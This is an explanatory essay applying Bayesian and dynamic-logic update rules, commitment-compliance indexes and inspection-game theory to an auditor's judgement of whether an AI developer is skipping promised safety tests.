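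Under the axiom for plain facts, if an event can happen, a fact holds after it exactly when it holds now. For knowledge, a party will know φ after event e if it knows now that φ will hold after every event it can't tell from e. So an auditor who won't be able to tell "test run" from "test skipped" can say today that they won't learn from the record which one happened.

The axiom for probability comes from the update rule. Write k(φ, e) for the occurrence probability of e under condition φ times the observation probability of e. Then

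P_new(ψ) = Σ k(φ, e) × P(φ holds, and ψ would hold after e) / Σ k(φ, e) × P(φ)

where both sums run over all the conditions and events. Every number on the right is available before the event. For the 70/30 record, the k's add up to 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54 for a lax developer and 0.68 for a careful one, so

P_new(lax) = 0.54 P(lax) / (0.54 P(lax) + 0.68 P(careful))

This is below 5% only if 0.513 P(lax) < 0.034 P(careful), which requires a prior for "lax" below 6.2%. For a clear record of a test, the limit is 7.7%. An auditor whose prior is 20% therefore knows before requesting any records that no single one will bring the probability of "lax" below 5%.

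Multiplying out the fraction leaves a weighted sum of probabilities on each side. The logic therefore needs inequalities between weighted sums to translate a statement about the future into an equivalent one about the present. The basic language of van Benthem and colleagues can only state that a probability equals a given number, so they add these inequalities from earlier work by Fagin and Halpern.

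Their completeness theorem follows from the axioms. Every statement about the effects of events has an equivalent that mentions no events, so proving the statement only requires proving its event-free equivalent. Fagin and Halpern had already found a complete set of axioms for event-free statements, meaning that every such statement true in all the models has a proof, so the larger logic is complete too. Because the result is relative, it extends to other kinds of model of the situation before the event, provided that a complete set of axioms is known for them and the language can express the weighted sums. The theorem doesn't make the proofs short. According to the 2006 draft, even for public announcements, the straightforward translation takes time exponential in the length of the statement.

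An auditor can use this calculation to decide whether a request is worth making. Suppose it will sign off on the developer if its belief in "lax" falls below 5% and open a full investigation if it rises above 50%. The developer offers one record, redacted so heavily that the auditor expects to lean 80/20 at most, either way. Its belief would then be 15.4% in the best case and 32.4% in the worst. Neither would change what the auditor does, so the record alone isn't worth arguing over. One unredacted record could trigger an investigation but couldn't justify signing off, while four could do either. As with any event model, the calculation covers only the outcomes on the auditor's list.

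### Whether the auditor needs three slots

The weight 0.532 in the first table is 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.7, and grouping the factors differently does not change the product. In the 2006 draft, van Benthem and colleagues stated this as two theorems.

The auditor can fold the observation probabilities into the occurrence probabilities by multiplying each occurrence probability by the matching observation probability. This gives 0.665 and 0.015 for a careful developer and 0.42 and 0.12 for a lax one. The auditor then drops the observation probabilities. Every update comes out the same, but the meaning of the events changes from "the developer ran the test" to something like "the developer ran the test and the auditor got this signal of it". The new numbers also no longer add up to 1 for either kind of developer. According to the draft, this is unavoidable, and it is up to the modeller to decide whether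 the new events are natural.

The other theorem instead moves the occurrence probabilities into the observation probabilities. The auditor has to split each event by condition, so that "test run" becomes "a careful developer runs the test" and "a lax developer runs the test". The four products, scaled to add up to 1, become the observation probabilities. The resulting model agrees with the original on every statement in the language. It is a strange way to describe an observation, though, because the auditor gives different weights to two events that would look identical even to someone in the room.

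If the occurrence and observation probabilities can each take over the other's role, one of them might seem unnecessary. Van Benthem and colleagues concede that, because of this regrouping, their system may technically fall within the scope of the earlier ones, and that ordinary probability theory could handle their examples. They still separate prior, occurrence and observation because they find the three intuitively distinct, and because the separation makes a model easier to reuse, since the same process can then be recognised under different conditions of observation. *An encounter with probability* (van Benthem, 2011) kept the three-part scheme.

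That answer seems right for an auditor. The arithmetic needs only a prior and one combined number for each kind of developer, 0.68 and 0.54 in the example. But if the developer later hands over the unredacted record, an auditor who kept the 70/30 separate can replace it with 100/0 and change nothing else. An auditor who kept only 0.68 and 0.54 has to reconstruct where they came from. The inputs also come from different people and invite different objections. A document examiner can defend the 70/30, while the 95% and 60% are claims about how companies behave, which the developer may well dispute. The auditor mustn't carry out both reductions and then use both results, because, as the 2006 draft warns, some of the probabilities would then count twice.

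The weights in the observation slot depend on the event but not on the kind of developer. If lax developers redact more heavily than careful ones, the haziness of a record is itself evidence about the developer, and the auditor can't express that by adjusting the 70/30 weights. The auditor has to treat "the developer redacts the record" as part of the event and give it an occurrence probability for each kind of developer.

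### Events that the auditor may miss

Detection probability, the chance that a breach leads to a finding, enters the model in the same way. The auditor splits "test skipped" into "skipped and found" and "skipped and not found". If a careful developer skips 5% of its tests, a lax developer skips 40%, and the auditor's checks catch half of all skipped tests, each of the two new events has a probability of 2.5% for the careful developer and 20% for the lax one. The probabilities of "test run" stay at 95% and 60%, and in this example the checks never report a test as skipped when it was run.

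Suppose the audit finds nothing. The auditor can't tell "test run" from "skipped and not found", so it gives them equal observation probabilities and gives "skipped and found" a probability of zero. It shouldn't favour "test run" because developers usually run their tests, since the occurrence probabilities already include that. A clean audit then has a probability of 0.95 + 0.025 = 0.975 with a careful developer and 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 with a lax one. In general, this probability is 1 minus the product of the share of skipped tests and the detection probability. The auditor's belief that the developer is lax therefore falls from 20% to 17.0%.

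| Detection probability | Belief in "lax" after one clean audit | Clean audits needed to get below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13.6% | 4 |
| 50% | 17.0% | 8 |
| 25% | 18.6% | 17 |
| 10% | 19.4% | 44 |

The last column assumes that each audit covers a different deployment and that missing one skipped test doesn't make the auditor more likely to miss the next.

A finding, however, raises the belief to 66.7% in every row. The detection probability multiplies the chance of a finding by the same factor for both kinds of developer, so it cancels out. An auditor with poor methods rarely finds a skipped test, but when it does, the finding raises the belief as much as it would for an auditor with better methods.

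This no longer holds if one kind of developer hides its breaches better. If the auditor catches half of a careful developer's skipped tests but only a quarter of a lax one's, a clean audit lowers the belief that the developer is lax only to 18.8%. A finding raises it to 50% instead of 66.7%, because a lax developer skips eight times as many tests but is only four times as likely to have one found.

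## Choosing a rule for doubtful or unexpected evidence

In the release-test example, the auditor gave a blacked-out record a weight of 70 to 30 in favour of "test run", and its belief that the developer is lax fell from 20% to 16.6%. Suppose a colleague reads the same record and reports, "I'm 70% sure that they ran the test." The colleague may mean that the record alone favours a run by 70 to 30, or that they are 70% sure after combining the record with everything else they know. The auditor put the chance of a run at 88% before it saw the record, so a final figure of 70% would count against the developer.

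### What "70% sure" can mean

A weight on the evidence goes into the product update, which multiplies it by the prior and occurrence probabilities. A final belief goes into Jeffrey's rule, which *Paraconsistent and paracomplete probabilities* (2026) traces to a 1965 book by Richard Jeffrey. To apply it, the auditor divides the states into cases, sets a new probability for each case, and keeps the old proportions inside each one:

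P_new(s) = P_old(s | φ) × P_new(φ)

where φ is the case that state s falls under. In the release test the cases are "run" and "skipped", and there are four states. Their prior probabilities are 0.76 (careful, run), 0.04 (careful, skipped), 0.12 (lax, run) and 0.08 (lax, skipped).

| | 70% as a weight on the record | 70% as the final belief |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a run before the record | 0.76 + 0.12 = 88% | 88% |
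| Chance of a run after the record | 0.616 / 0.652 = 94.5% | 70% |
| Chance of "lax" if the test was run | 0.12 / 0.88 = 13.6% | 13.6% |
| Chance of "lax" if it was skipped | 0.08 / 0.12 = 66.7% | 66.7% |
| New belief in "lax" | 0.945 × 13.6% + 0.055 × 66.7% = 16.6% | 0.70 × 13.6% + 0.30 × 66.7% = 29.5% |

The columns differ only in the chance of a run after the record. For that chance to drop from 88% to 70%, the record must have been about three times as probable after a skipped test as after a completed one. So the colleague who means 70% as a final belief thinks the record points towards a skipped test.

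The gap can be wider, as an example in Jacobs (2018), *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind*, shows. A disease affects 1% of people, and a test for it is positive for 90% of the sick and 5% of the healthy. Someone reads the result in poor light and is 80% sure it is positive. Jeffrey's rule gives a 12% chance of disease. Pearl's method, which uses the same arithmetic as the product update, gives 3%. Jacobs suggests thinking of Jeffrey's rule as correcting a belief and Pearl's as improving it, but admits that this advice is vague.

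Either rule can reproduce the other's answer if the user first converts the input. *Evidence or Marginal?* (2026) credits this result to Chan and Darwiche. In the example, a weight of 24 to 76 in the product update gives the same 29.5% as a final belief of 70% in Jeffrey's rule. But the auditor has to know what the colleague meant by 70 before converting it, and can't tell that from the number alone.

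van Benthem and colleagues compare the rules on an object in a dark room. It is equally likely to be red, yellow, green, brown or black, so the chance that its colour is dark (brown or black) is 2/5. An observer glimpses it and gives "dark" 3/4. The product update weighs dark at 2/5 × 3/4 = 6/20 and light at 3/5 × 1/4 = 3/20, which makes dark 2/3 likely. Jeffrey's rule makes it 3/4 likely. Van Benthem and colleagues doubt that an observer in this story should throw the prior away. The product's answer lies between 2/5 and 3/4 because the prior favoured light and the glimpse favoured dark. If both favour the same answer, the product update goes past both, as it did in moving from 88% to 94.5%.

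Jeffrey's rule suits an auditor who accepts somebody else's final judgement, such as that of a specialist who has read the whole file, including everything the auditor knows. Grünwald and Halpern proved in *Updating Probabilities* that the rule gives the right answer only under a condition on how the information reaches the user. Here, the specialist's report must carry no information about the developer beyond whether the test took place. If the specialist put the probability of the test having taken place at 70% partly because the staff were evasive, and lax companies have more evasive staff, the rule misses part of the evidence.

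### What to write down

One way to find out what a colleague meant is to ask what figure they would have given for a blank page. Someone who reports weights would say 50%, and someone who reports final beliefs, 88%. This works because, as Jacobs points out, Pearl's method leaves a belief unchanged when the evidence favours nothing, while Jeffrey's rule leaves it unchanged when the new figure equals the one already predicted.

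The auditor's working papers should separate the evidence from the conclusion. For the blacked-out record, the auditor could write: "This record is about 2.3 times as probable if the developer ran the test as if it skipped it. It raises the probability that the developer ran the test from 88% to 94.5%." A reviewer who starts from a different prior can reuse the 2.3 but not the 94.5%, which depends on the first auditor's prior.

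The order in which final beliefs are reported also matters. Suppose one colleague reports a final belief of 90% that the test took place, and another then reports 70%. Under Jeffrey's rule the later figure replaces the earlier one, so the belief in "lax" ends at 29.5%, or at 18.9% if the reports come in the opposite order. *Quantum Belief Characterization* (2026) explains that such evidence has meaning only relative to what the person believed when receiving it. If 90 and 70 are instead weights on two independent records, the product update gives a belief in "lax" of 14.0% in either order.

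The 70% can also be a share of deployments. Suppose the auditor has clear records for ten deployments, seven with a test and three without. If it puts 70% into Jeffrey's rule, it again gets a 29.5% probability of "lax". If it treats the ten results as independent given the type of developer, it multiplies the odds of "lax" by 0.60/0.95 seven times and by 0.40/0.05 three times, and gets 84%. *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data* (2024) attributes the difference between the two rules, when there are several pieces of evidence, to this independence assumption. Here the auditor should accumulate the evidence from the ten records, but Jeffrey's rule averages the ten separate conclusions.

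### A rule with adjustable weights

The product update counts the prior, the occurrence probability and the observation probability equally. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap argued in 1952 that a rule for learning also needs a policy, because somebody has to decide how much past experience counts against the latest news. van Benthem and colleagues build this idea into their rule with three exponents between 0 and 1:

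new weight of (s, e) = P(s | φ) × P(φ)^α × pre(s, e)^β × P(e)^γ

Here φ is the condition that holds in state s, and the auditor divides each weight by the total over all the pairs that can happen. An exponent of 1 counts a probability in full. An exponent of 0 turns it into 1, so it has no influence. The first factor has no exponent because evidence about φ should not disturb unrelated beliefs, such as where one parked the car. (The formal definition in the paper prints P(s)^α instead of P(φ)^α. That version would not reduce to the product update when all three exponents are 1, so the one above, from the text just before it, must be the intended one.)

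To apply this to the blacked-out record, let the conditions be "run" and "skipped", and suppose there are two possible signals, one that only a completed test can produce and one that only a skipped test can produce. Their observation probabilities are 70% and 30%. The prior probabilities of the four states already include the 95% and 60%, so β makes no difference here.

| (α, β, γ) | Policy | Chance of a run | Belief in "lax" |
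|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | plain product update | 94.5% | 16.6% |
| (1, 0, 0) | keep the prior and ignore the weights on the new evidence | 88.0% | 20.0% |
| (0, 0, 0) | ignore both | 50.0% | 40.2% |
| (0, 0, 1) | Jeffrey's rule | 70.0% | 29.5% |
| (½, 1, 1) | count the prior at half strength | 86.3% | 20.9% |
| (1, 1, ½) | count the new evidence at half strength | 91.8% | 18.0% |

An auditor who uses (1, 0, 0) can still learn a little, because evidence can rule out a state completely. With (0, 0, 0), all the conditions become equally probable, which van Benthem and colleagues describe as "I don't know what to think anymore".

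(0, 0, 1) matches Jeffrey's rule only if each condition has its own signal. In the original set-up, the conditions are "careful" and "lax", and either kind of developer can run or skip a test. With that set-up, (0, 0, 1) would discard the 95% and 60% along with the prior, so the belief in "lax" would be 50% whatever the record showed.

### Evidence the auditor thought impossible

All these rules fail if the auditor gave the evidence a probability of zero. Conditioning on B means dividing by P(B), and zero divided by zero is undefined. Jeffrey's rule has the same problem because it uses the old proportions within each case, which are undefined for a case with probability zero.

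Baltag and Smets (2008), in *Probabilistic dynamic belief revision*, argue that a theory of belief has to deal with evidence that had probability zero. Suppose that believing something means giving it a probability of at least 99.9%, and that anyone who believes several things also believes them all together. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets, a person then believes of each ticket that it will lose, and so believes that no ticket will win, even though one must. A large enough lottery creates the same problem for any threshold below 100%. Baltag and Smets therefore equate belief with probability 1. People believe false things, so they will sometimes learn something to which they gave probability zero.

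If an auditor is 99.9% sure that each of 1,000 test records is genuine, and any mistakes are independent, the chance that all 1,000 are genuine is only about 37%.

Baltag and Smets use Popper functions, named after the philosopher Karl Popper. Ordinary probability theory defines the probability of A given B as a ratio of two other probabilities. A Popper function μ(A | B) takes conditional probability as basic, so it can have a value even when B has probability zero. It has to satisfy three axioms:

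- μ(A | A) = 1
- μ(A or B | C) = μ(A | C) + μ(B | C), if A and B cannot both happen and C is not empty
- μ(A and B | C) = μ(A | B and C) × μ(B | C)

With finitely many states, the auditor can derive the whole function by comparing states in pairs, asking how probable s is given that the truth is either s or t. Suppose the auditor considers four states: a careful developer with genuine records, a lax one with genuine records, a single manager who forges records, and a company that forges them as a policy. Three numbers are enough: careful gets 80% against lax, lax gets 100% against the forging manager, and the manager gets 90% against the company policy. The auditor is certain at first that the records are genuine, but if it then finds a forged one, it assigns 90% to the manager and 10% to the company. Harper, in *Rational Belief Change, Popper Functions and Counterfactuals*, also used these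 functions to let people revise evidence they had already accepted.

Under the update rule of Baltag and Smets, new evidence that is certain overrides the old belief wherever they conflict. If only the old belief is certain, it survives. Otherwise the odds multiply as usual. Suppose the auditor is certain that the developer ran a test, and a whistleblower says that it didn't. The auditor's belief doesn't change if it is 99% sure that the whistleblower is truthful, but reverses completely if it is 100% sure. Baltag and Smets describe the same jump with a lie that does or doesn't fully persuade its hearer. If the auditor were initially 99.9% sure that the test was run, its belief would change more gradually. A whistleblower it trusted at 99% would raise its probability that the test was skipped to 9%, and a second whistleblower, independent and equally credible, would raise it to 91%.

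True information can also mislead someone who starts from certainty. In an audit version of another of their examples, the auditor is sure that the developer ran the test and that the chief executive has not seen the result. If that were ruled out, it would next believe that the developer skipped the test. It considers the third possibility, that the developer ran the test and the chief executive has seen the result, the least plausible, but this is the truth. Someone then correctly tells the auditor that if the developer ran the test, the chief executive has seen the result. This rules out the auditor's original belief, so it becomes certain that the developer skipped the test, which is false. If it had instead given the three possibilities probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%, it would have ended with 20% on the truth.

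Aucher (2007), in *Interpreting an action from what we perceive and what we expect*, instead proposes infinitesimals, numbers above zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. A surprising state gets the probability ε, and a far more surprising one gets ε². Adding ε to an ordinary number has a negligible effect, but the ratio of two infinitesimals can be an ordinary number. The auditor could give the forging manager and the forging company probabilities of 0.9ε and 0.1ε, which would become 90% and 10% after the auditor finds a forgery, as with the Popper function.

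Aucher's example shows how a surprise can change one belief and leave another alone. A professor is convinced that a colleague lectures on Thursday and that his voice message said he would visit on Thursday. When he tells her that he lectures on Tuesday, she changes her mind about the lecture but remains convinced of what the message said, since nothing has contradicted it. Being wrong about the lecture alone was a surprise of order ε, while being wrong about both would have been one of order ε².

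An auditor should be more careful with Aucher's formula for ordinary evidence. The formula first calculates the probability of each event from what the observer perceived and expected, then divides that probability among the states in their old proportions. This is why Aucher says it agrees with Jeffrey's rule. If the only states are "careful" and "lax", and both kinds of developer can skip a test, the probability of "lax" stays at 20% even after a clear record of a skipped test. The auditor therefore has to use four states, which combine the type of developer with whether the test took place.

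For most audits, the simplest protection is to avoid certainty, both at the start and when updating on evidence. If the auditor reads a seemingly clear record of a skipped test as 99 to 1 instead of 100 to 0, its belief that the developer is lax is 63.0% instead of 66.7%. This slightly lower confidence lets it still correct its belief if the developer later proves that the record was wrong. The auditor should also keep its earlier figures because, as Richardson (2025) points out in *Learning with Confidence*, nobody can work out the earlier belief from the belief after full conditioning.

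Small probabilities are also hard to justify. If an auditor gives forgery a 1 in 1,000 chance and then finds evidence that is 1,000 times as probable with forgery as without it, the probability of forgery rises to about 50%. If the auditor had started at 1 in 10,000, it would rise to about 9%. The auditor should report how much the answer depends on the starting probability. A Popper function avoids this choice but still needs fallback probabilities, which are more credible if the auditor wrote them down before finding the surprising evidence.

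### Whether an auditor may discount its prior or its newest evidence

An auditor who doubts its prior does better to repeat the calculation with several priors than to discount the prior with an exponent below 1. The prior may be little more than a guess, since the 20% for "lax" rests on a view about AI companies that nobody has tested against many audits, while the record is at least a real document. But an exponent below 1 pushes the conditions towards equal probability instead of expressing ignorance, so the result depends on how the auditor happened to divide them. With (0, 0, 0), the belief in "lax" doubled to 40.2%, although the auditor was supposedly ignoring everything. If the auditor now splits "skipped" into "skipped on purpose" and "skipped by oversight", with the same mix of developers in each, the belief becomes 49%, because skipping now gets two thirds of the probability instead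 of half.

Developers also change, for example through a new safety lead or a merger, and that is a better reason to discount old beliefs. If α is ½ in every update on the same question, each update halves the weight of earlier evidence, so after ten more updates a piece of evidence has less than a thousandth of its original weight. But this discounts breaches as quickly as good conduct, so a lax developer would only have to wait for its breaches to stop counting. It is safer to add a state in which the developer changed on a given date, and to use the evidence to judge whether it did.

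An auditor may need to discount new evidence because its source is doubtful or because it repeats evidence they already have. If ten records come from one folder and carry the same information, setting γ = 1/10 makes them count as one. Richardson argues more generally that trust in an observation is different from its probability. In the simplest of his rules, a person who trusts a clear record 70% moves 70% of the way to the belief that full trust would produce. In the release-test example, this lowers the belief in "lax" from 20% to 15.5%, which is another answer that "70% sure" might produce.

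The objection is that the auditor can express the same doubt more openly. Setting γ to ½ for a 70/30 record has almost the same effect as giving the record 60/40. An auditor who writes 60/40 and explains why makes a claim that a document examiner can dispute, whereas using an exponent leaves the reason unstated. Van Benthem and colleagues acknowledge that Baltag and Smets already work this way, keeping a single rule and putting the information about trust into the description of the signal. This seems better for an audit.

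For quantities, auditors can use a standard method to calculate how much the newest evidence should count. Suppose an auditor estimates that staff used a model for 10 hours before its review, with a standard deviation of 4 hours. A new analysis of the logs gives 18 hours, with an independent error whose standard deviation is 3 hours. The Kalman filter, a method for combining noisy measurements that Richardson uses as an example, gives the new figure a weight of 4² / (4² + 3²) = 0.64. This is more than the old estimate's weight only because the new figure is more precise. The combined estimate is 15.1 hours, with a standard deviation of 2.4 hours.

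If an auditor uses adjustable weights, it should fix them before it sees the evidence. After the blacked-out record, the belief in "lax" ranged from 16.6% to 40.2% depending only on the exponents, so an auditor that chose them afterwards could justify either a clean opinion or an investigation. Always following the latest evidence has a further drawback when the developer supplies the documents, because the developer can save its most reassuring one for last.

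## Estimating how likely a developer is to break a commitment

The release-test example uses three invented figures: a 20% chance that the developer is lax, and test rates of 95% for careful developers and 60% for lax ones. A real auditor can estimate such figures from whether AI developers kept their earlier promises, or from what a developer would gain by breaking one. Both methods leave a wide range of possible figures, so the auditor also has to check whether its verdict holds across that range.

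### Scores for keeping promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that had signed eight safety commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats, and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

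A zero in these scores means that the search found too little public evidence, not necessarily that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company may have good security reasons for not describing how it guards its weights. If a company keeps a share k of its promises and publishes convincing evidence for a share e of the ones it keeps, its score is k × e. A score of 53% could therefore come from a company that keeps every promise and documents about half of them, or from one that keeps about half and documents them all. If the published evidence is accurate, the share of broken promises could be anywhere from 0 to 47%.

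Even that upper limit is doubtful, because some of the credit was easy to earn. The commitment on watermarking had the highest average, 92%, but half the companies make no audio or image models and so met it automatically. Wang and colleagues also gave companies credit for a step towards a commitment when their other conduct worked against it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

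Two regular indexes are broader, but neither measures whether developers keep their commitments. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose, from training data sources to number of users. The average was 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Changes to the indicators and the list of companies may explain part of the drop, but Meta, Mistral and OpenAI each lost at least 14 points. Companies that wrote their own reports for the index scored considerably higher, so a score partly reflects how much effort a company put into answering.

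For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies, using evidence on 37 indicators. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades cover the quality of a company's safety work, including its test results, its research and its plans for extreme risks. A company could keep every promise it made and still fail because it had promised very little. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. It also finds it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice, because companies control what they disclose.

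None of these scores gives a frequency. An auditor who wants to replace the 95% and the 60% needs to know how many of a developer's deployments had a test before them, and a tick against "internal red-teaming" doesn't show this. Audits would produce such counts, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that outside checks of whether developers follow their own frameworks remain limited and that no standardised external audits exist. The wording of the commitments is another obstacle. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks and found many commitments too vague for anyone to determine whether the company had kept them.

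The scores are more useful for setting the prior than for estimating the occurrence probabilities. Companies' scores differ widely, which supports treating "careful" and "lax" as separate hypotheses and not starting with a probability near 0% or 100% for either.

### Promises that change

A developer can also avoid a breach by rewriting the commitment. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every public version he could retrieve of twelve developers' safety frameworks and traced the commitments through twelve revisions. Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a non-binding section.

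Developers had published some account of eight of these revisions. For 64% of the material changes in those eight, a reader of the account could not have learned that the particular commitment had changed and in which direction. The figure falls to 30% if the account only has to mention the general kind of commitment. On the stricter standard, readers would have missed 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings. OpenAI, for example, had committed to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version of its framework had only a discretionary clause about third-party evaluation, and its twelve-item list of changes did not mention this.

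Zhu used language models to help classify the changes and to check the results, and no other person classified them independently. The models' classifications often differed from his on whether a change was fully or only partly announced, though their overall rates were within a few points of his. He doesn't claim that the companies meant to hide anything.

An auditor has to judge each deployment against the version of the commitment in force on that day. Suppose a developer promised a test before every internal deployment, and in March changed this to every "major" internal deployment. An auditor who uses only the current text will find no fault with an untested minor deployment in February, although it was a breach. Auditing a whole year's records this way will underestimate how often the developer breaks its promises.

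A weakened promise is weaker evidence of a developer's type than it might seem. Weakenings outnumbered strengthenings in nine of the twelve revisions, and the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a danger line. If careful developers weaken their promises nearly as often as lax ones, the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

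### The inspection game

An auditor with little data on past conduct can reason from the developer's incentives. Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s, first for arms control. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) lists auditing and environmental surveillance among the later uses.

In the simplest version, the developer either keeps a promise or breaks it, and the auditor either audits or doesn't. Each chooses without seeing the other's choice. Suppose the developer gains 2 by breaking the promise if the auditor doesn't audit. An audit always finds a breach, and the developer then loses the gain and incurs a penalty of 8. The auditor loses 1 by auditing and 10 by missing a breach. In the table, the developer's payoff comes first.

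| | Auditor audits | Auditor doesn't audit |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps the promise | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Developer breaks the promise | −8, −1 | 2, −10 |

No pair of fixed choices by the auditor and developer is stable. If the auditor always audits, the developer keeps its promise, so the auditor could save the cost of auditing by stopping. The developer would then break the promise, and auditing would become worthwhile again. The only stable outcome, or Nash equilibrium, is for both to choose at random, each with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by switching.

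Let q be the probability of an audit. The developer gets 0 from keeping the promise and 2(1 − q) − 8q from breaking it. These are equal when 2 = 10q, so the audit rate is 20%.

Let p be the probability of a breach. The auditor loses 1 if it audits and 10p on average if it doesn't. The two losses are equal when p = 1/10, so the breach rate is 10%.

If the penalty rises from 8 to 18, the first equation becomes 2(1 − q) = 18q, and the audit rate halves to 10%. The breach rate stays at 10%, because the penalty doesn't appear in the auditor's equation. The heavier penalty would make breaches unattractive at the old audit rate, so the auditor can lower the rate to the point where the developer is again indifferent between breaching and complying.

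A developer's chance of skipping a test may well depend on how often somebody checks, so an auditor who measures a 5% breach rate in a year of frequent audits can't assume that the rate will be the same when audits are rare. Tsebelis made this point about crime and policing in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*. He gave the name "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" to the mistake of treating a rational opponent as if it were the weather, which doesn't change in response to what people do.

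### What the result depends on

Weissing and Ostrom (1991) replied that Tsebelis's result holds only in some cases. Several assumptions behind the 10% and 20% figures are questionable in an AI audit.

The breach rate depends most on who bears the loss from a missed breach. The 10% rate is for an auditor that loses 10 when it misses one. When an AI company hires its own auditor, as the signatories of the White House accord have agreed to do, much of the harm from a missed breach may fall on the public. If the auditor loses only 2, the breach rate rises to 50%.

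Audits also miss some breaches. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) includes the probability that an inspection catches an offender and still finds a single equilibrium in which both sides randomise. If an audit detects a breach with probability d, the equilibrium rates in the example become 2/(10d) for audits and 1/(10d) for breaches. If audits find half of all breaches, the audit rate doubles to 40% and the breach rate doubles to 20%. If they find fewer than one in five, even constant auditing doesn't deter the developer, who still expects to gain from a breach.

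A developer may keep its gain even if the auditor catches it, for instance if it has already released the model ahead of a competitor. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) makes this assumption, so the audit rate is the gain divided by the penalty. With a gain of 2, the audit rate is 25% for a penalty of 8 and 11% for a penalty of 18. The breach rate is still 10%.

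The result changes most if the auditor can commit in advance. According to *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), an inspector who can commit to a randomised plan makes the other side act legally for as long as inspections remain. Suppose the auditor in the example commits to auditing 21% of the time. Breaking the promise is then worth 2 × 0.79 − 8 × 0.21 = −0.10 to the developer, so the developer keeps it. The auditor loses 0.21 on average, compared with 1 in the equilibrium without commitment. A heavier penalty does help here, since an audit rate of 11% would be enough with a penalty of 18. A law that requires yearly audits, as Illinois's will from 2028, is a commitment of this kind, although it deters only breaches that the yearly audit is likely to catch.

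The 10% rate is also consistent with different mixes of developers. Every developer might break one promise in ten, or one developer in ten might break every promise. The auditor's calculation is the same in both cases, but the first is a claim about occurrence probabilities and the second is a claim about priors. If 80% of developers would never break the promise, whatever the incentives, the other 20% must break it half the time for the overall rate to be 10%. If 95% would never break it, the overall rate can't exceed 5%, so an audit costs more than it saves. The auditor then stops auditing, and the remaining 5% of developers break the promise every time.

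### What the developer learns from silence

In the simple game, the developer knows how often the auditor audits. In practice, it has to estimate this from experience. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026) models repeated interactions between a firm and an inspector, here a developer and an auditor, each unsure of the other's type. The developer is either committed, and always complies, or strategic, and complies only when that is in its interest. The auditor is either constrained, with a low fixed chance of auditing in each period, or functioning, in which case it chooses between low and high effort, and high effort makes an audit more likely.

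In each period the auditor and the developer both see one of three signals: no audit, a clean audit, or a detected breach, which ends the relationship. Audits sometimes miss breaches. A clean audit is evidence about both sides, because functioning auditors complete audits more often and committed developers always pass them. A period without an audit is evidence only about the auditor, because the developer's behaviour doesn't affect whether an audit takes place.

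Let μ be the developer's belief that the auditor is constrained, c the audit rate of a constrained auditor and x that of a functioning one. After a period with no audit, the new belief is

μ′ = μ(1 − c) / (μ(1 − c) + (1 − μ)(1 − x))

Each silent period multiplies the odds that the auditor is constrained by (1 − c)/(1 − x), where c and x are the chances that a constrained and a functioning auditor audit in a given period. If c is 10% and x is 50%, the multiplier is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. A developer that starts with a 20% belief that the auditor is constrained would raise it to about 31% after one silent period, and the audit rate it expects would fall from 42% to about 38%.

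| Silent periods in a row | Belief in "constrained" | Expected audit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 42% |
| 1 | 31% | 38% |
| 2 | 45% | 32% |
| 3 | 59% | 26% |
| 4 | 72% | 21% |
| 5 | 83% | 17% |

Under the payoffs of the inspection game, the developer gains from a breach once it expects an audit less than 20% of the time. It reaches that point here after the fifth silent period, although neither kind of auditor has changed its behaviour. A clean audit after the third silent period would have lowered the developer's belief that the auditor is the kind that rarely audits from 59% to 23%, because it would have multiplied the odds by 0.1/0.5.

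This simple threshold leaves out the later gains that a developer in Lukyanov's model loses when the auditor detects a breach. Because it would lose all of them, the developer may comply for longer than the threshold implies. Lukyanov's main theorem, which covers this case, assumes that a functioning auditor audits more often than a constrained one even at low effort, that the payoffs meet certain conditions, and that the developer is not already too likely to be committed. Under these assumptions, after a long enough unbroken silence, every strategic developer breaks the rules and every functioning auditor makes its greatest effort. Lukyanov calls this the capacity trap. The auditor works hard because breaches are now likely, but the developer doubts that the auditor is able to act, so the effort doesn't deter it. Further silence makes the developer expect even fewer audits.

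The theorem holds in every sequential equilibrium, which roughly means that both sides always respond as well as they can, given beliefs that fit what they have seen. It doesn't show that the trap is common. In Lukyanov's numerical example, the trap begins after at most 61 consecutive periods of silence if both sides value the next period half as much as the present one, and at most 575 if they value it 90% as much. Clean audits can also lead to conditions in which the theorem doesn't apply. If a functioning auditor at low effort audits no more often than a constrained one, silence is not necessarily evidence that the auditor is constrained. The model is also purely theoretical, and it doesn't fit a developer that pays a fine and carries on as before.

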